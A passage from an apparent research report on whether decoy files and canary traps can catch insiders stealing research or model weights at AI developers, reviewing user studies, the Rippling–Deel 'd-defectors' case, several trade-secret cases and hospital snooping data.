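Those 25 people also know best what is worth stealing from it, and the decoy cannot catch them. Many of the other 975 may have good reasons to browse there, as Dr. Chen did when she needed another team's recipe. People who change teams still know about their old team's decoys. The arrangement makes the most sense for folders that other teams can open but rarely need to, and such folders are less common where access is broad.

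Replacing decoys frequently would make such knowledge go out of date. Decoys need refreshing anyway, because Weinberg notes that companies rename services and reorganize teams, so a decoy built from an old profile gradually stops matching the company. But knowledge can spread quickly within a team. If each of 25 members has a 2% chance per week of discovering that a file is fake, and anyone who discovers this tells the others, the chance that the whole team knows is 40% after one week and 87% after four.

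Honest colleagues who have learned to avoid the old decoys also won't recognize their replacements. Voris and colleagues warn that false alarms may rise for a while when an organization pushes new decoys onto people's computers. Some of those alarms will also expose the new decoys, because a researcher will probably work out that a file was fake when security asks about it.

A decoy that raises an alert only after a deliberate step, such as logging in with a fake key, seems more promising because honest staff do not have to recognize it. A researcher can open the file that contains the key and believe its contents without setting off the alert. The security team loses some coverage, however, because a traitor who wants only model weights may never try the key.

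Voris and colleagues describe a variant for cloud storage that serves fake data when it detects unusual access. A legitimate user who gets fake data by mistake is supposed to recognize it, then answer questions to prove their identity. On a research team, neither part is likely to work. Someone who receives a slightly altered version of another team's training recipe may not notice, and could use a week of computing time on it. A traitor can pass any identity check, since the account is theirs.

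### Staff who know where the decoys are

Some staff have to know about a decoy, however good it is. For the decoy checkpoint, they include whoever made it and the two people who receive the alerts. The storage administrators may also need to know, because otherwise they might delete 140 gigabytes that nobody seems to use. The person whose account appears as the file's owner may need to know too. Other engineers could identify the decoy from the alert rules. Voris and colleagues add that in cloud systems, everyone with access to the infrastructure can typically reach every resource, so more people may know about the decoy than the security team intends.

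Bowen and colleagues put privileged users at the top of their four levels. They compare the problem of recognizing decoys to encryption, where an attacker can know exactly how a system works and still fail without the key. Similarly, someone could know that an organization uses decoys without being able to identify them. The comparison holds for most employees, but not for the person who keeps the list of decoys.

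A thief who knows which files are decoys can avoid them and take the real ones, and so can anyone the thief tips off. A year without alerts is therefore no evidence that the storage administrators are honest. This is a serious gap for an AI developer, because many of the people who know the decoys can also copy model weights without searching for them. This group also overlaps heavily with the insiders Anthropic excluded from the scope of its ASL-3 standard in 2025.

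An organization can reduce the problem by having two small groups plant decoys separately, without knowing where the other's are, and send their alerts to different people. An administrator who helped with one set might still open a decoy from the other. Both sets would probably depend on the same storage log, though, and an administrator who can edit that log can remove the evidence. The organization could copy each log entry, as it is written, to a system that the storage administrators cannot change, but that system would also need an administrator.

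## Do decoys catch insiders in experiments?

In the best-known experiment on decoys, all 40 mock thieves set off an alert within ten minutes. They were masqueraders who had never seen the files before. There is almost no comparable evidence on traitors, and the experiment that most resembled an employee stealing research did not use decoys.

### Stealing from a coworker's computer

Ben Salem and Stolfo, of the Columbia group, published two user studies on decoy documents in 2011. Ben Salem's doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2012), describes both in full.

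In one experiment, computer science students at Columbia played thieves. Each read a story in which they were short of money and a coworker had won an undeserved promotion. The coworker had gone to lunch for 15 minutes without logging out. The student's task was to find anything on the coworker's computer that might bring in money, and to hide what they were doing. Ben Salem chose this length because earlier research had found that malicious users work in frantic bursts of less than 15 minutes. Most students seem to have taken the role seriously. One tried to block the view of the monitor with his body, and many cleared the browser's history.

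The computer held more than 100,000 files, at least 80 of which contained personal information worth stealing. Ben Salem planted 10, 20, 30 or 40 decoys on the computer and tested each number on ten students. The students knew that someone was monitoring them but not that some files were fake. The sensor recognized decoys by a hidden keyed code and raised an alert when a student read, copied or compressed one.

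All 40 students touched at least one decoy, 17 of them in the first minute and another 10 in the second. The average time to detection was 3.6 minutes with 10 decoys and between 1.2 and 1.6 minutes with more. If the true detection rate were 90%, the chance of catching all 40 would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so the rate for thieves like these is probably above 90%.

Adding decoys does little if the thief searches where there are none. The two slowest detections took about ten minutes, even though those students faced 40 and 30 decoys. One student mainly wanted the coworker's online banking and ignored the documents folder, which held most of the decoys. The other guessed that anything valuable would be in the administrator's files.

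Students with only 10 decoys on the computer still touched them 5.6 times on average. Each student would have had to open about 56,000 files at random to do that. The decoys did better than chance because they were in obvious places. Ben Salem had chosen these places by asking 52 other students where they would put the decoys. The three decoys that thieves were most likely to open were in desktop folders called "Important", "Notes" and "Insurance". One contained medical test results, which had little to do with making money. About 88% of the touches came from browsing folders and 12% from using a search tool. Ben Salem concludes that being easy to find matters more for a decoy than being tempting.

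Decoys also made up a large share of the files that would tempt a thief. If the 80 files with personal information were all real, that share was a ninth in the easiest condition for the thieves and a third in the hardest. A developer with thousands of real checkpoints would need a great many decoys to match that.

Ben Salem also tested whether honest people would touch the decoys. Ten students had to borrow the coworker's computer to finish an urgent project because their own hard drive had failed. Ten more had no reason to use it. With 30 decoys on the computer, the thieves averaged nine touches each, and the students with no reason to use it made none. The thesis reports an average of 0.05 for the borrowers, which must be a misprint, since a single touch among ten people would make the average 0.1. The true figure was presumably low.

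But neither honest group needed to look through the coworker's files, and Ben Salem did not test anyone in the position of the researcher searching for last spring's checkpoint.

### Owners who planted their own decoys

The other study measured false alarms. Ben Salem asked 52 students to plant decoys on their own computers and recorded every access to the decoys for about a week. The students were split into four groups of 13, and each student in a group planted 10, 20, 30 or 40 decoys, depending on the group. The students chose the file names and locations themselves. One named a decoy "TaxReturnSylvia.pdf" because he knew nobody named Sylvia.

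The group with 10 decoys per person touched decoys twice in total. The totals were 6 with 20 decoys, 9 with 30 and 24 with 40. Ben Salem infers that false alarms grow faster than the number of decoys. The evidence for this is weak, because one student made 9 of the 24 touches in the last group. The other 12 students made 15, compared with the 11 or so that the rate in the 30-decoy group would predict, and chance could easily explain that difference.

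The students averaged about 0.8 false alarms per person per week. That is a lot for people who had planted the decoys themselves only days earlier, especially since Ben Salem ignored all alerts from the first hour. Software probably set off some of the alarms. Decoys in the music folder produced many false alarms, most likely because media players scan the folder for new songs and open whatever they find.

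Location strongly affected both detections and false alarms. Decoys in one place caught 28 of the 40 mock thieves and caused no false alarms, while those in four other places caused several false alarms and caught nobody. Ben Salem recommends 20 decoys per computer as the best compromise. For a research organization, that number matters less than why some places worked so well. Presumably, the owner rarely went there but a stranger would. A folder used by a whole team also gets occasional visits from honest colleagues on other teams, who could set off the decoys.

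### Combining decoys with search habits

Ben Salem then used decoys to improve behavioral monitoring. Strangers tend to search files more widely than an owner who knows them. A program modeled how each of 18 owners normally searched and compared later activity with that pattern every two minutes. It ignored clearly normal activity and raised an alert for clearly abnormal activity. In doubtful cases, it raised an alert only if the person had also touched more decoys than the owner usually did by accident.

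The program detected all the mock thieves from search habits alone, but it wrongly flagged 1.12% of the owners' two-minute periods. With decoys added, it wrongly flagged only 0.77% and still detected 99.94% of the thieves' activity. The lower false-alarm rate amounts to one false alarm every 260 minutes of use, or nearly two in an eight-hour day, which Ben Salem calls still relatively high.

Combining the two signals helps because an owner's unusual searches and accidental decoy touches are mostly unrelated. In shared research storage, they would often have the same cause. A researcher looking for an old result in another team's folders would search widely, which would make them more likely to open a decoy. Decoy touches would then add much less to what the search signal already shows.

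Ben Salem suggested that the method could be extended to traitors on file servers but did not test this. The Columbia group's later work also focused on masqueraders. Voris, Jermyn and colleagues proposed placing decoys automatically to stop masqueraders (*Fox in the trap*, 2015). Voris, Song and colleagues ran a large study of decoys as part of active authentication, which continually checks that the person at the keyboard is the account's owner (*Active authentication using file system decoys and user behavior modeling*, 2019).

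### Three traitors on a live network

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, has run two experiments in which the thieves were traitors. *Analysis and Detection of Malicious Insiders*, by Maybury, Chase and colleagues, describes one that grew out of a six-month workshop on spies inside US intelligence agencies. Spitzner, who had proposed using honeytokens against insiders, was a coauthor.

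Three people played malicious insiders on part of MITRE's own network, which had 75 active users. "Pal," modeled on real spies, was an analyst who looked at material outside the job. "Jill" administered a news service, and "Jack" was a system administrator who set out to damage the network. The experiment ran from December 2003 to February 2004, and the researchers collected more than 11 million log records.

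The honeytoken was a web page listing fictitious agents in the region that interested Pal. One detection program treated a visit to the page as one warning sign among many, including failed logins, after-hours badge use and encrypted email to outside addresses. It found two of the three insiders. It put Pal on a watch list on January 9, a month after Pal's malicious activity began, and issued an alert on February 6. It wrongly identified between 0% and 3% of users as insiders, depending on the threshold.

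Another program compared activity with models of how spies behave. It put Pal on its watch list after two days, issued an alert after eight, and eventually detected all three insiders. It also put Jill on the watch list 18 days before she did anything suspicious, which looks more like a lucky false alarm than early detection.

Maybury and colleagues give no separate results for the honeytoken. They do not report when Pal opened the page or whether any honest user did, so nobody can tell how much it contributed. The experiment also favored the defenders in Pal's case, because the people who built the detectors had seen a model of Pal's behavior beforehand. Three insiders are too few to estimate any method's detection rate for traitors.

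### Employees stealing trade secrets

MITRE's other experiment was much better controlled. In *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness*, Caputo, Stephens and colleagues (2009) recruited 61 MITRE employees, including administrative, technical and managerial staff, and randomly assigned them to play a malicious or an honest employee. Both roles involved having money problems and gathering information on a topic. In the malicious role, participants had accepted a better-paid job that required them to bring inside information about a sensitive contract. In the honest role, they were doing research for a prestigious team and would earn a promotion if they did well.

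Each participant had 10 hours over seven days to search the company's intranet and the internet on a monitored laptop. They thought they were testing software that blocks keystroke logging, and the person running the sessions did not know the hypotheses either. The researchers excluded a few participants who guessed the purpose or did not complete the task properly.

The malicious employees took as much as they could, handing in an average of 375 megabytes. The honest employees averaged 69 megabytes and were more likely to select and summarize what they found. The malicious group also spread the work over more sessions and often browsed project sites and colleagues' shared folders instead of searching directly for the details they wanted.

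The experiment used no decoys, so it gives only indirect evidence of how well they would have worked. In the earlier store of 10,000 files with 50 decoys, someone who takes 100 random files has a 39.6% chance of hitting a decoy. Someone who takes a fifth as many, 20, has about a 10% chance. So decoys might catch people who take files in bulk about four times as often as people who choose carefully.

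*Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* (Caputo, Maloof and Stephens, 2009) discusses early results from this experiment alongside tests of Elicit, a behavioral monitoring system. In *ELICIT*, Maloof and Stephens report that the system detected 84% of insiders who used information outside the scope of their duties. This is encouraging for companies with clear limits on what each person needs to see. It is much harder to define what falls outside researchers' duties when their employer wants them to read other teams' work.

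The table compares the experiments on the points that matter most for a research workplace.

| Experiment | Who played the thief | Did they know the files? | Did honest people have reason to browse? | Decoys and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Salem, mock thieves | 40 masqueraders | No | No | 10 to 40 decoys caught everyone within ten minutes |
| Ben Salem, owners | Nobody | The owners did, and had planted the decoys | Yes, in their own files | 10 to 40 decoys caused 41 false alarms among 52 people in about a week |
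| Maybury and colleagues | Three traitors | Partly, from their assigned roles | Yes, as part of ordinary work | One honeytoken, with no separate result |
| Caputo and colleagues | Employees playing traitors | They knew the company, but not necessarily the topic | Yes, for their assigned research | No decoys; malicious employees took about five times as much data |

### How different thieves must be

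A decoy is useful only if thieves touch it much more often than honest people do. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model that can be used to calculate how much more often.

Suppose a store contains n decoys and a person comes across each of them at an average rate of λ times a week. The chance that this person touches at least one decoy within T weeks is:

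1 − e^(−nλT)

Adding decoys or watching for longer raises this chance for traitors and honest staff alike. If honest staff touch decoys at rate λ_b and traitors at rate λ_m, and the organization wants to catch a traitor with probability q, the chance that an honest person also sets off an alert is at least:

1 − (1 − q)^(λ_b/λ_m)

If an organization wants to catch 99% of traitors, and traitors touch decoys five times as often as honest staff, about 60% of honest staff will set off an alert over the same period. If traitors touch decoys 100 times as often, the figure is 4.5%, or 45 people in a research staff of 1,000. If the two groups touch decoys equally often, it is 99%. The number of decoys does not appear in the formula, so the organization can reduce false alerts without catching fewer traitors only by raising the ratio of traitors' touches to honest staff's, for instance through better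 placement.

Mehrani and colleagues also examine waiting for a second or third contact before raising an alert. In their example with the five-to-one ratio, waiting for two contacts reduces the share of honest staff who set off an alert to 28%, and waiting for three reduces it to 16% or 6%, depending on how fast traitors make the third. They assume that a traitor returns to the same decoy 40 times as often as an honest person does, and that honest people never return to it a third time. They chose these rates to illustrate the model and did not measure them.

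In a checkpoint store, the opposite pattern seems at least as likely. A traitor needs to copy a model only once, while a researcher who mistakes the decoy for a real model may load it for several tests. If so, waiting for more contacts would help the traitor avoid detection.

When Mehrani and colleagues compare the costs of different thresholds, they also assume a group of five employees, one of whom is malicious. A research staff of 1,000 with one malicious member would have 999 honest people instead of four, so false alarms would count about 250 times as much in the calculation.

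### How far the results apply to a researcher

Ben Salem's results should apply reasonably well to a stranger who gets into a researcher's account and explores her laptop or home folder. The detection rate might be lower than in the experiment, since a thief looking for model weights has no reason to open a folder called "Insurance", and a professional may expect decoys.

They apply less well to a traitor who wants another team's work. This person also has to search, and will copy far more than they need if they behave like MITRE's malicious employees. An engineer who collects everything they can find before joining a competitor could well pick up a decoy. But honest colleagues also search other teams' folders, and no experiment has measured how often they would pick one up. Without that number, nobody can calculate the ratio in Mehrani and colleagues' formula.

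The high detection rates barely apply to a traitor who takes files from their own project and has no need to search. Ben Salem similarly argues that when insiders already have legitimate access, opening a sensitive document is not necessarily evidence of bad intent, though taking it out of the organization and using it is. The thesis therefore does not cover insiders who know that a system contains decoys.

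Shabtai and colleagues ran a second experiment, on people misusing access they were supposed to have. According to *WiP* (2024), students played bankers who could earn more by diverting loan requests, some of which were fake. The students were seeing each request for the first time, but a researcher may have created the files and so might spot a decoy more easily.

In their survey *Adversarial Reconnaissance Mitigation and Modeling*, Roy, Sharmin and colleagues (2023) wrote that nobody had yet measured how well such tools work against insiders, who probably know about them. Ben Salem and Stolfo had measured this for masqueraders 12 years earlier, but the claim still seems true of insiders who know the files and expect decoys. No preprint from 2024 to 2026 appears to have tested decoys on real employees. Mehrani and colleagues offer a model, and *Honeyquest* used questionnaires that showed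 people file listings and other technical material containing decoys.

The gap exists partly because real cases are hard to study. Ben Salem and Stolfo point out in *On the Design and Execution of Cyber-Security User Studies* that few organizations admit to insider breaches, because they worry about liability and their market value. Employees can also be reluctant to be monitored. Participants in a study by Caputo and colleagues would not allow monitoring software on their own computers, so the researchers had to provide separate laptops and could not observe how people mix a theft with their normal work.

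An AI developer could avoid that problem, since its storage service can log access without any software on people's laptops. The developer could plant decoys in a shared checkpoint store, count how often staff access them over several months, and ask a few consenting researchers to try to steal a model during that time. Some of those researchers would have to come from the team that trained the model, because otherwise the experiment would again test only people who have to search for it.

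## Have decoys caught insiders in practice?

In the best-known real case, a decoy helped expose an employee who later swore that he had passed his company's secrets to a rival. The company sells payroll software and does no AI research, and it already suspected him when it set the decoy. As far as the public record shows, accused or convicted insiders at four companies with large research staffs came to light in other ways.

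### The "d-defectors" channel

Rippling and Deel sell competing payroll and human resources software. In March 2025, Rippling sued Deel in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that Deel had cultivated a spy among Rippling's employees. Rippling gave its version of events in the press release announcing the suit, *Lawsuit Alleges $12 Billion "Unicorn" Deel Cultivated Spy, Orchestrated Long-Running Trade-Secret Theft* (Rippling, 2025).

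Rippling's security team first noticed odd activity on Slack, the company's chat system. Over more than four months, Keith O'Brien, a payroll manager in Dublin, had run more than 6,000 searches. He searched for "Deel" an average of 23 times a day. The results included prices, notes from sales meetings and conversations with customers who were thinking of leaving Deel.

The logs showed who was searching but not who, if anyone, was receiving the results. Rippling alleges that it then took these steps:

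1. It set up a Slack channel called "d-defectors" and left it empty.
2. Its general counsel wrote a letter that mentioned the channel and implied that it held messages Deel would want to see. The complaint, as The Tech Sales Newsletter quotes it in *Corporate espionage is a "growth hack"*, explains that Rippling expected Deel to activate its spy when it feared damaging press, because the spy had first revealed himself that way.
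3. It sent the letter to only three people: Deel's chairman, who is also the chief executive's father, Deel's head of US legal affairs, and an outside lawyer.
4. It watched the search logs. Within hours, O'Brien searched for "d-defectors" for the first time. According to FindLaw, a legal information site, he also searched for the name of someone who had supposedly posted there.

On March 14, court-appointed solicitors met O'Brien at Rippling's Dublin office with an order for him to hand over his phone. Rippling says he locked himself in a bathroom and then left, after being warned that he could go to jail for not complying. Rippling filed the suit three days later.

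In a sworn statement presented in the Irish High Court on April 2, O'Brien said that he had passed "a lot" of confidential information to Deel's chief executive (The Irish Times, *Former Irish Rippling employee says he passed information to rival firm*, 2025). He admitted that Deel paid him €5,500 a month (Echo Live, *Judge satisfied with letter from law firm explaining 'no knowledge' of surveillance*). His account is much stronger evidence than Rippling's press release, but he had a reason to support Rippling's story, since he began cooperating only after the company sued him.

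Deel denies the claims. In a defamation suit it filed in Delaware in April 2025, Deel argues that Rippling pressured O'Brien into telling an "implausible" story and that he was really a whistleblower with concerns about Rippling's accounting (Claims Journal, 2025).

The court has not yet decided whether Rippling's allegations are true. In February 2026, Judge Charles Breyer ruled only that the allegations of racketeering and trade secret violations were sufficient for the suit to proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel* (2026). On September 25, 2026, he declined to revisit that ruling, as Stan (2026) reports in *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case*. He also refused to bar O'Brien's testimony, although O'Brien had declined to answer more than 100 of Deel's questions and requests, partly to avoid incriminating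 himself. Breyer sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration.

### Why the bait worked

Rippling was testing one suspicion, and O'Brien could have learned of the bait in very few ways. The channel's name was made up, so he was unlikely to type it unless someone had told him about it. His usual search for "Deel" would not have matched it.

The search record puts a rough upper limit on the chance that O'Brien searched for the name by coincidence. If someone makes 6,000 searches without using a certain name, the true rate at which they use it is probably below one in 2,000 searches (with 95% confidence). O'Brien made about 50 searches a day, so the chance that he would use the name on any given day was at most about 2.5%. The real chance was surely far lower, because the name was new and meant nothing outside the letter.

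Rippling also used its decoy to test only one suspect, whose searches already looked bad, and it had to watch him for only a few hours. If it had left the "d-defectors" channel open for a year and investigated everyone who looked inside, it would have had many clicks to explain, because the company has thousands of employees and a bored one might well click on a name like that. Investigators usually face this problem when they leave a decoy for anyone to find, since they have to pick out one thief from a large and mostly honest staff.

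The method resembles a canary trap in reverse, since Rippling planted the information outside the company and waited for it to turn up inside.

If Rippling describes the search correctly, it showed that news of the channel traveled from the letter to O'Brien within hours, but not who passed it on. A company that receives a legal letter may well show it to several people, so the chain could have included more than three people. Rippling claims in one part of its press release that the honeypot "conclusively" proved the involvement of Deel's senior leadership, and in another that the spying was run by top executives "or its legal representatives". The second claim is closer to what a search log can support.

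Rippling could have learned more by giving each recipient a different channel name, since O'Brien's search would then have shown which copy of the letter prompted it. But the recipients might have compared copies and noticed the difference.

Two other explanations need ruling out. Someone at Rippling who knew about the test might have mentioned the channel to O'Brien, which is a reason to tell very few people. A whistleblower in touch with Deel, as Deel describes O'Brien, might also have searched for the channel. The search is good evidence of contact between O'Brien and Deel, but payment and motive have to be established from other evidence, such as O'Brien's sworn statement.

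An AI developer that suspects a rival has a source among its researchers could copy this design. Its lawyers could mention an invented project name in a letter to the rival, and its security team could watch for anyone who searches for that name internally. Broad access would cause few false alarms, because a researcher looking for last spring's checkpoint might open thirty folders but would have no reason to search for the invented name.

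The design has narrow uses, though. The developer must already suspect a particular recipient and have a believable way to reach them, and the insider must be taking requests from outside. An engineer who collects files for their next job has nobody to pass them the bait. A patient spy could also avoid detection by waiting a few weeks before looking, or by scrolling through the list of channels instead of searching.

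### Four cases from research-heavy companies

None of the following cases is publicly known to have involved a decoy. The table shows what revealed each case and whether the insider might have touched decoys if the company had planted them.

| Case | What revealed it | Might a decoy have worked? | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Min, DuPont, 2005 | Records of library use, which DuPont examined after he resigned | Very likely, because he read widely outside his field | Pleaded guilty in 2006; sentenced to 18 months in prison in 2007 |
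| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–2023 | A later upload, then news of his startup | Only if it sat close to his own work | A jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026 |
| Engineer sued by xAI, 2025 | A review of security logs | Perhaps, if he copied whole folders | Civil claims; an emergency order in September 2025 limited his work at OpenAI, without deciding whether he stole anything |
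| OpenAI engineer, 2026 | Staff found a recording device | Not against the recorder; perhaps against the alleged copying of files | Charged under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets; no conviction |

**Gary Min** was a research chemist at DuPont, which kept technical reports in a large electronic library. While he was arranging to join a competitor in 2005, he downloaded about 22,000 abstracts and opened about 16,700 full documents, according to federal prosecutors. That was roughly 15 times as much as the next heaviest user. Most of the material was unrelated to his research.

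Min is close to the ideal target for a decoy. He had legitimate access, so he was a traitor in the strict sense, but he was reading about products he had never worked on and would have had trouble spotting a fake report. If one document in 10,000 had been a decoy, someone opening 16,700 documents at random would have had an 81% chance of opening at least one decoy, compared with about 11% for the next heaviest user, who opened a fifteenth as many. With one decoy in 1,000, Min would almost certainly have set off an alert, but the next heaviest user would also have had a 67% chance of doing so.

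DuPont could have caught the chemist without decoys, however. Its records showed that he was reading 15 times more than anybody else, so he would have topped a monthly list of the heaviest users. But decoys would have given the company a reason to look before he handed in his notice.

**Linwei Ding**, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, much of it about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers. According to prosecutors, he pasted text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those.

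This would have defeated some of the sensors that work on ordinary thieves, because a beacon or a hidden keyed code stays in the original file when someone pastes the text elsewhere. A storage log could still have recorded him opening a decoy, and altered wording, as in a canary trap, would have survived the pasting.

Deciding where to put the decoy is the harder problem. Ding's job gave him access to much of this material, so he had less need than Min to look elsewhere. A fake design document would have had to be among the real ones his colleagues used, and he might have known that nobody was building the system it described. Google began to uncover the theft in December 2023, when it noticed him uploading more files. It searched his older network activity after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. By then the main uploads were more than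 seven months old.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer in August 2025. It alleges that in July he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system, a few days before he resigned to join OpenAI. xAI says it discovered the copying during a routine review of security logs about two weeks after he left.

An engineer should recognize a fake file more easily on his own laptop than anywhere else. But someone who copies a whole folder in a hurry may not stop to remove a file he doesn't recognize, so a decoy can catch even a well-informed thief. It can also flag an honest employee who backs up a laptop before returning it. If the copying took place on a single day, as xAI alleges, an alert read the next morning would have come too late to prevent it, but still more than two weeks before the log review.

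**The OpenAI engineer.** Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. The FBI arrested an engineer on October 9, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Security cameras had filmed him near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

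Prosecutors charged the former OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026). According to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026), prosecutors have since said that his personal computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from September, many about "what may be trade secrets". His lawyer replied, according to the same report, that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. In October, prosecutors had not said what he might have wanted to do with the recordings (Ortutay and Marcelo, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*, 2026).

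The alleged target here was a room where executives discussed research and strategy. A decoy file cannot detect someone who records a meeting, because that person does not touch any data. Decoys have the same weakness against a researcher who memorizes an idea.

Decoys might have had a better chance of detecting some of the other alleged conduct. Prosecutors say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). If one of those files had been a decoy, a log could have recorded him opening it. But the photograph would have left no trace on OpenAI's systems, so the alert would have looked like ordinary reading.

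Prosecutors also allege that he asked one of OpenAI's internal AI agents which meeting rooms its leaders used and where they met outside partners. A company could include a decoy in the agent's answer, such as an "executive briefing room" that hosts no meetings and has a camera at the door. Many people have an innocent reason to ask where executives meet, but hardly anyone has a reason to attach something to the back of the television in that room.

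Something like this may have happened by accident. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, the charging document includes a surveillance image dated October 5, five days after staff found the recorder. It shows a man whom the document identifies as the engineer looking behind a television where a recorder had been. Once staff knew about the hiding place, it worked much like a decoy, because anyone who checked it would have had to explain why. As at Rippling, the company already knew what it was looking for.

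The case is at an early stage. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first ordered the engineer detained, then on November 24 granted release on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." The engineer was to pay half the bond himself, and three friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, citing his ties to Saudi Arabia, and a hearing was due on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

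In the cases of Min, Ding and the xAI engineer, the employer eventually found, or says it found, the evidence in records it already kept, but only after the files had gone. Decoys might have led the employers to search sooner, but so might having someone read the logs every day.

### What AI developers have made public

Outsiders know very little about whether AI developers use decoys against their own staff. Anthropic's 2024 plan for honeypots with fake model weights is unusually specific, but the company has not published any results from them.

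RAND recommends canary traps at its fourth security level, which shows that security experts consider the method suitable for a very well-protected developer. The recommendation is not evidence that any developer has adopted canary traps or caught anyone with them.

More is public about monitoring than about decoys. Google researchers have described Facade, a system that looks for unusual access by employees, and OpenAI reportedly uses a version of ChatGPT to search for the sources of leaks. OpenAI has also hired from the CIA, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Former intelligence officers will be familiar with canary traps, but this doesn't show that they have set any at OpenAI.

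A developer's silence about decoys is weak evidence of whether it uses them, because developers without decoys have nothing to announce and those with good ones have an obvious reason not to describe them.

### The cases nobody hears about

The public hears about a decoy mainly when it works and the organization has a reason to publicize it. Rippling wanted to win a lawsuit and embarrass a rival, so it issued a press release with the details on the day it sued. If O'Brien had never searched for the channel, Rippling would probably have deleted it without telling anyone.

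Suppose, for example, that 20 companies run a test like Rippling's. In five of them, the suspect searches for the decoy channel and the company sues. In twelve, nothing happens, either because the suspect is innocent or because they are careful. In the other three, an innocent employee hears about the channel from a colleague, searches for it and is questioned by security. People who follow the news would hear only about the five lawsuits and could conclude that the test always works.

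The cases of the three innocent employees are the least likely to become public. Their employer does not want to publicize the mistake, and they may not want their names linked to an accusation of spying. If one of them leaves with a settlement, its terms may forbid both sides to discuss what happened.

Some successes also go unreported. Ben Salem and Stolfo noted that few organizations admit to insider breaches, and a company that catches a thief with a decoy may prefer to dismiss the person quietly and keep using the decoy. Court filings don't have to list every method an employer used, so a decoy could have played a part in any of the four cases above without appearing in the public record.

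The comparison of those four cases is itself biased because it includes only people who were caught or accused. Min read so much that he stood out by a factor of 15, and Ding publicly pitched a startup while he still worked for Google. The table would not include an engineer who copied one checkpoint from their own project and told nobody, who is also the kind of insider a decoy is least likely to catch.

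News reports therefore cannot be used to calculate a success rate, no matter how many there are. An organization that wanted one would have to record every decoy it planted, every contact with a decoy, and the outcome of every inquiry, including those that wrongly suspected someone.

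## How often do honest researchers trigger decoys?

No public study appears to have counted how often honest researchers set off decoys in a shared store of research files. The closest figure comes from Ben Salem's students, who planted decoys on their own computers and still touched them about three times a week for every 100 decoys. At that rate, a developer with 50 decoys would get about 80 false alarms a year. The true number could be much higher, because hundreds of people use a shared store, or lower, because many of its folders go unopened for months.

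### Why honest people open decoys

In a research group, most people who open a decoy are probably looking for something useful. They can come across one without browsing, because a search for "tokenizer comparison" on the company's internal search engine can return a decoy with a matching title. The more closely a decoy's title resembles real work, the more often it will appear in honest researchers' searches.

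Honest employees also trigger decoys out of curiosity. Security teams choose titles that tempt thieves, but the same titles can tempt bored colleagues. Plenty of honest employees would open a folder called "reorg_plan_confidential" even though it wouldn't help their research, especially when people are worried about layoffs.

Some staff will open a decoy because they suspect a security problem. An engineer who notices a cloud key in a shared configuration file might test whether it still works before contacting the security team, which would set off the kind of alert that is hardest to explain innocently. A colleague who sees a folder called "weights_for_external_transfer" may open it because it looks as if someone is stealing a model. The most conscientious employees are more likely than others to make these checks.

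### Curiosity in hospitals

The best evidence on curiosity comes from hospitals, which can compare the records an employee opens with the patients that employee is treating. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* reports that from January to July 2018, a monitoring system at a large academic medical center flagged 444 medical staff for opening records without permission. These were real records, not decoys. The count isn't a rate, and it could be a small share of the staff, since a large medical center can employ many thousands of people.

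The center emailed 219 of the 444 employees on the night of the access to say that it had noticed. Four of them accessed records without authorization again, compared with 90 of the 225 (40%) who received no email, according to HealthITSecurity's *Employee Email Warnings Reduce EHR Snooping, Unauthorized PHI Access*. The difference suggests that many of the staff were curious or careless rather than determined, although a thief might also stop after such an email. The repeat rate among those who received no email suggests that waiting for a second contact with a decoy before raising an alert would not filter out all the curious people.

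Some snooping is extensive. The Hospitalist describes a Washington state hospital that paid $240,000 to settle an investigation into 23 emergency department security guards. They had allegedly opened the records of 419 patients, about 18 per guard, with no job-related purpose. Other cases are closer to idle exploration. In *Curiosity gone too far*, Dunlop (2023), writing under a pseudonym, confesses to snooping two weeks into the third year of medical school, while learning to use the records software.

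A hospital privacy chief quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Curiosity killed the cat — and got the hospital employee fired* divides people who gain improper access into those with "ill intentions" and those who can't resist looking. The account name also doesn't always show who looked. In a survey of 299 medical staff described by Ben-Gurion University, 73% said they had used a colleague's password to open patient records.

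Some hospitals have tried Spitzner's idea of a fake celebrity patient. In an article from around 2009, HealthLeaders quoted Gary Nichols, the security chief of an Arizona health insurer, as saying that such records have "spectacular results". But Nichols had only heard about them from others and gave no figures. The article advises hospitals to create five famous patients but avoid implausible ones, such as Madonna in central Montana. It also advises them to make sure staff know the rules against snooping and cannot open the records by accident.

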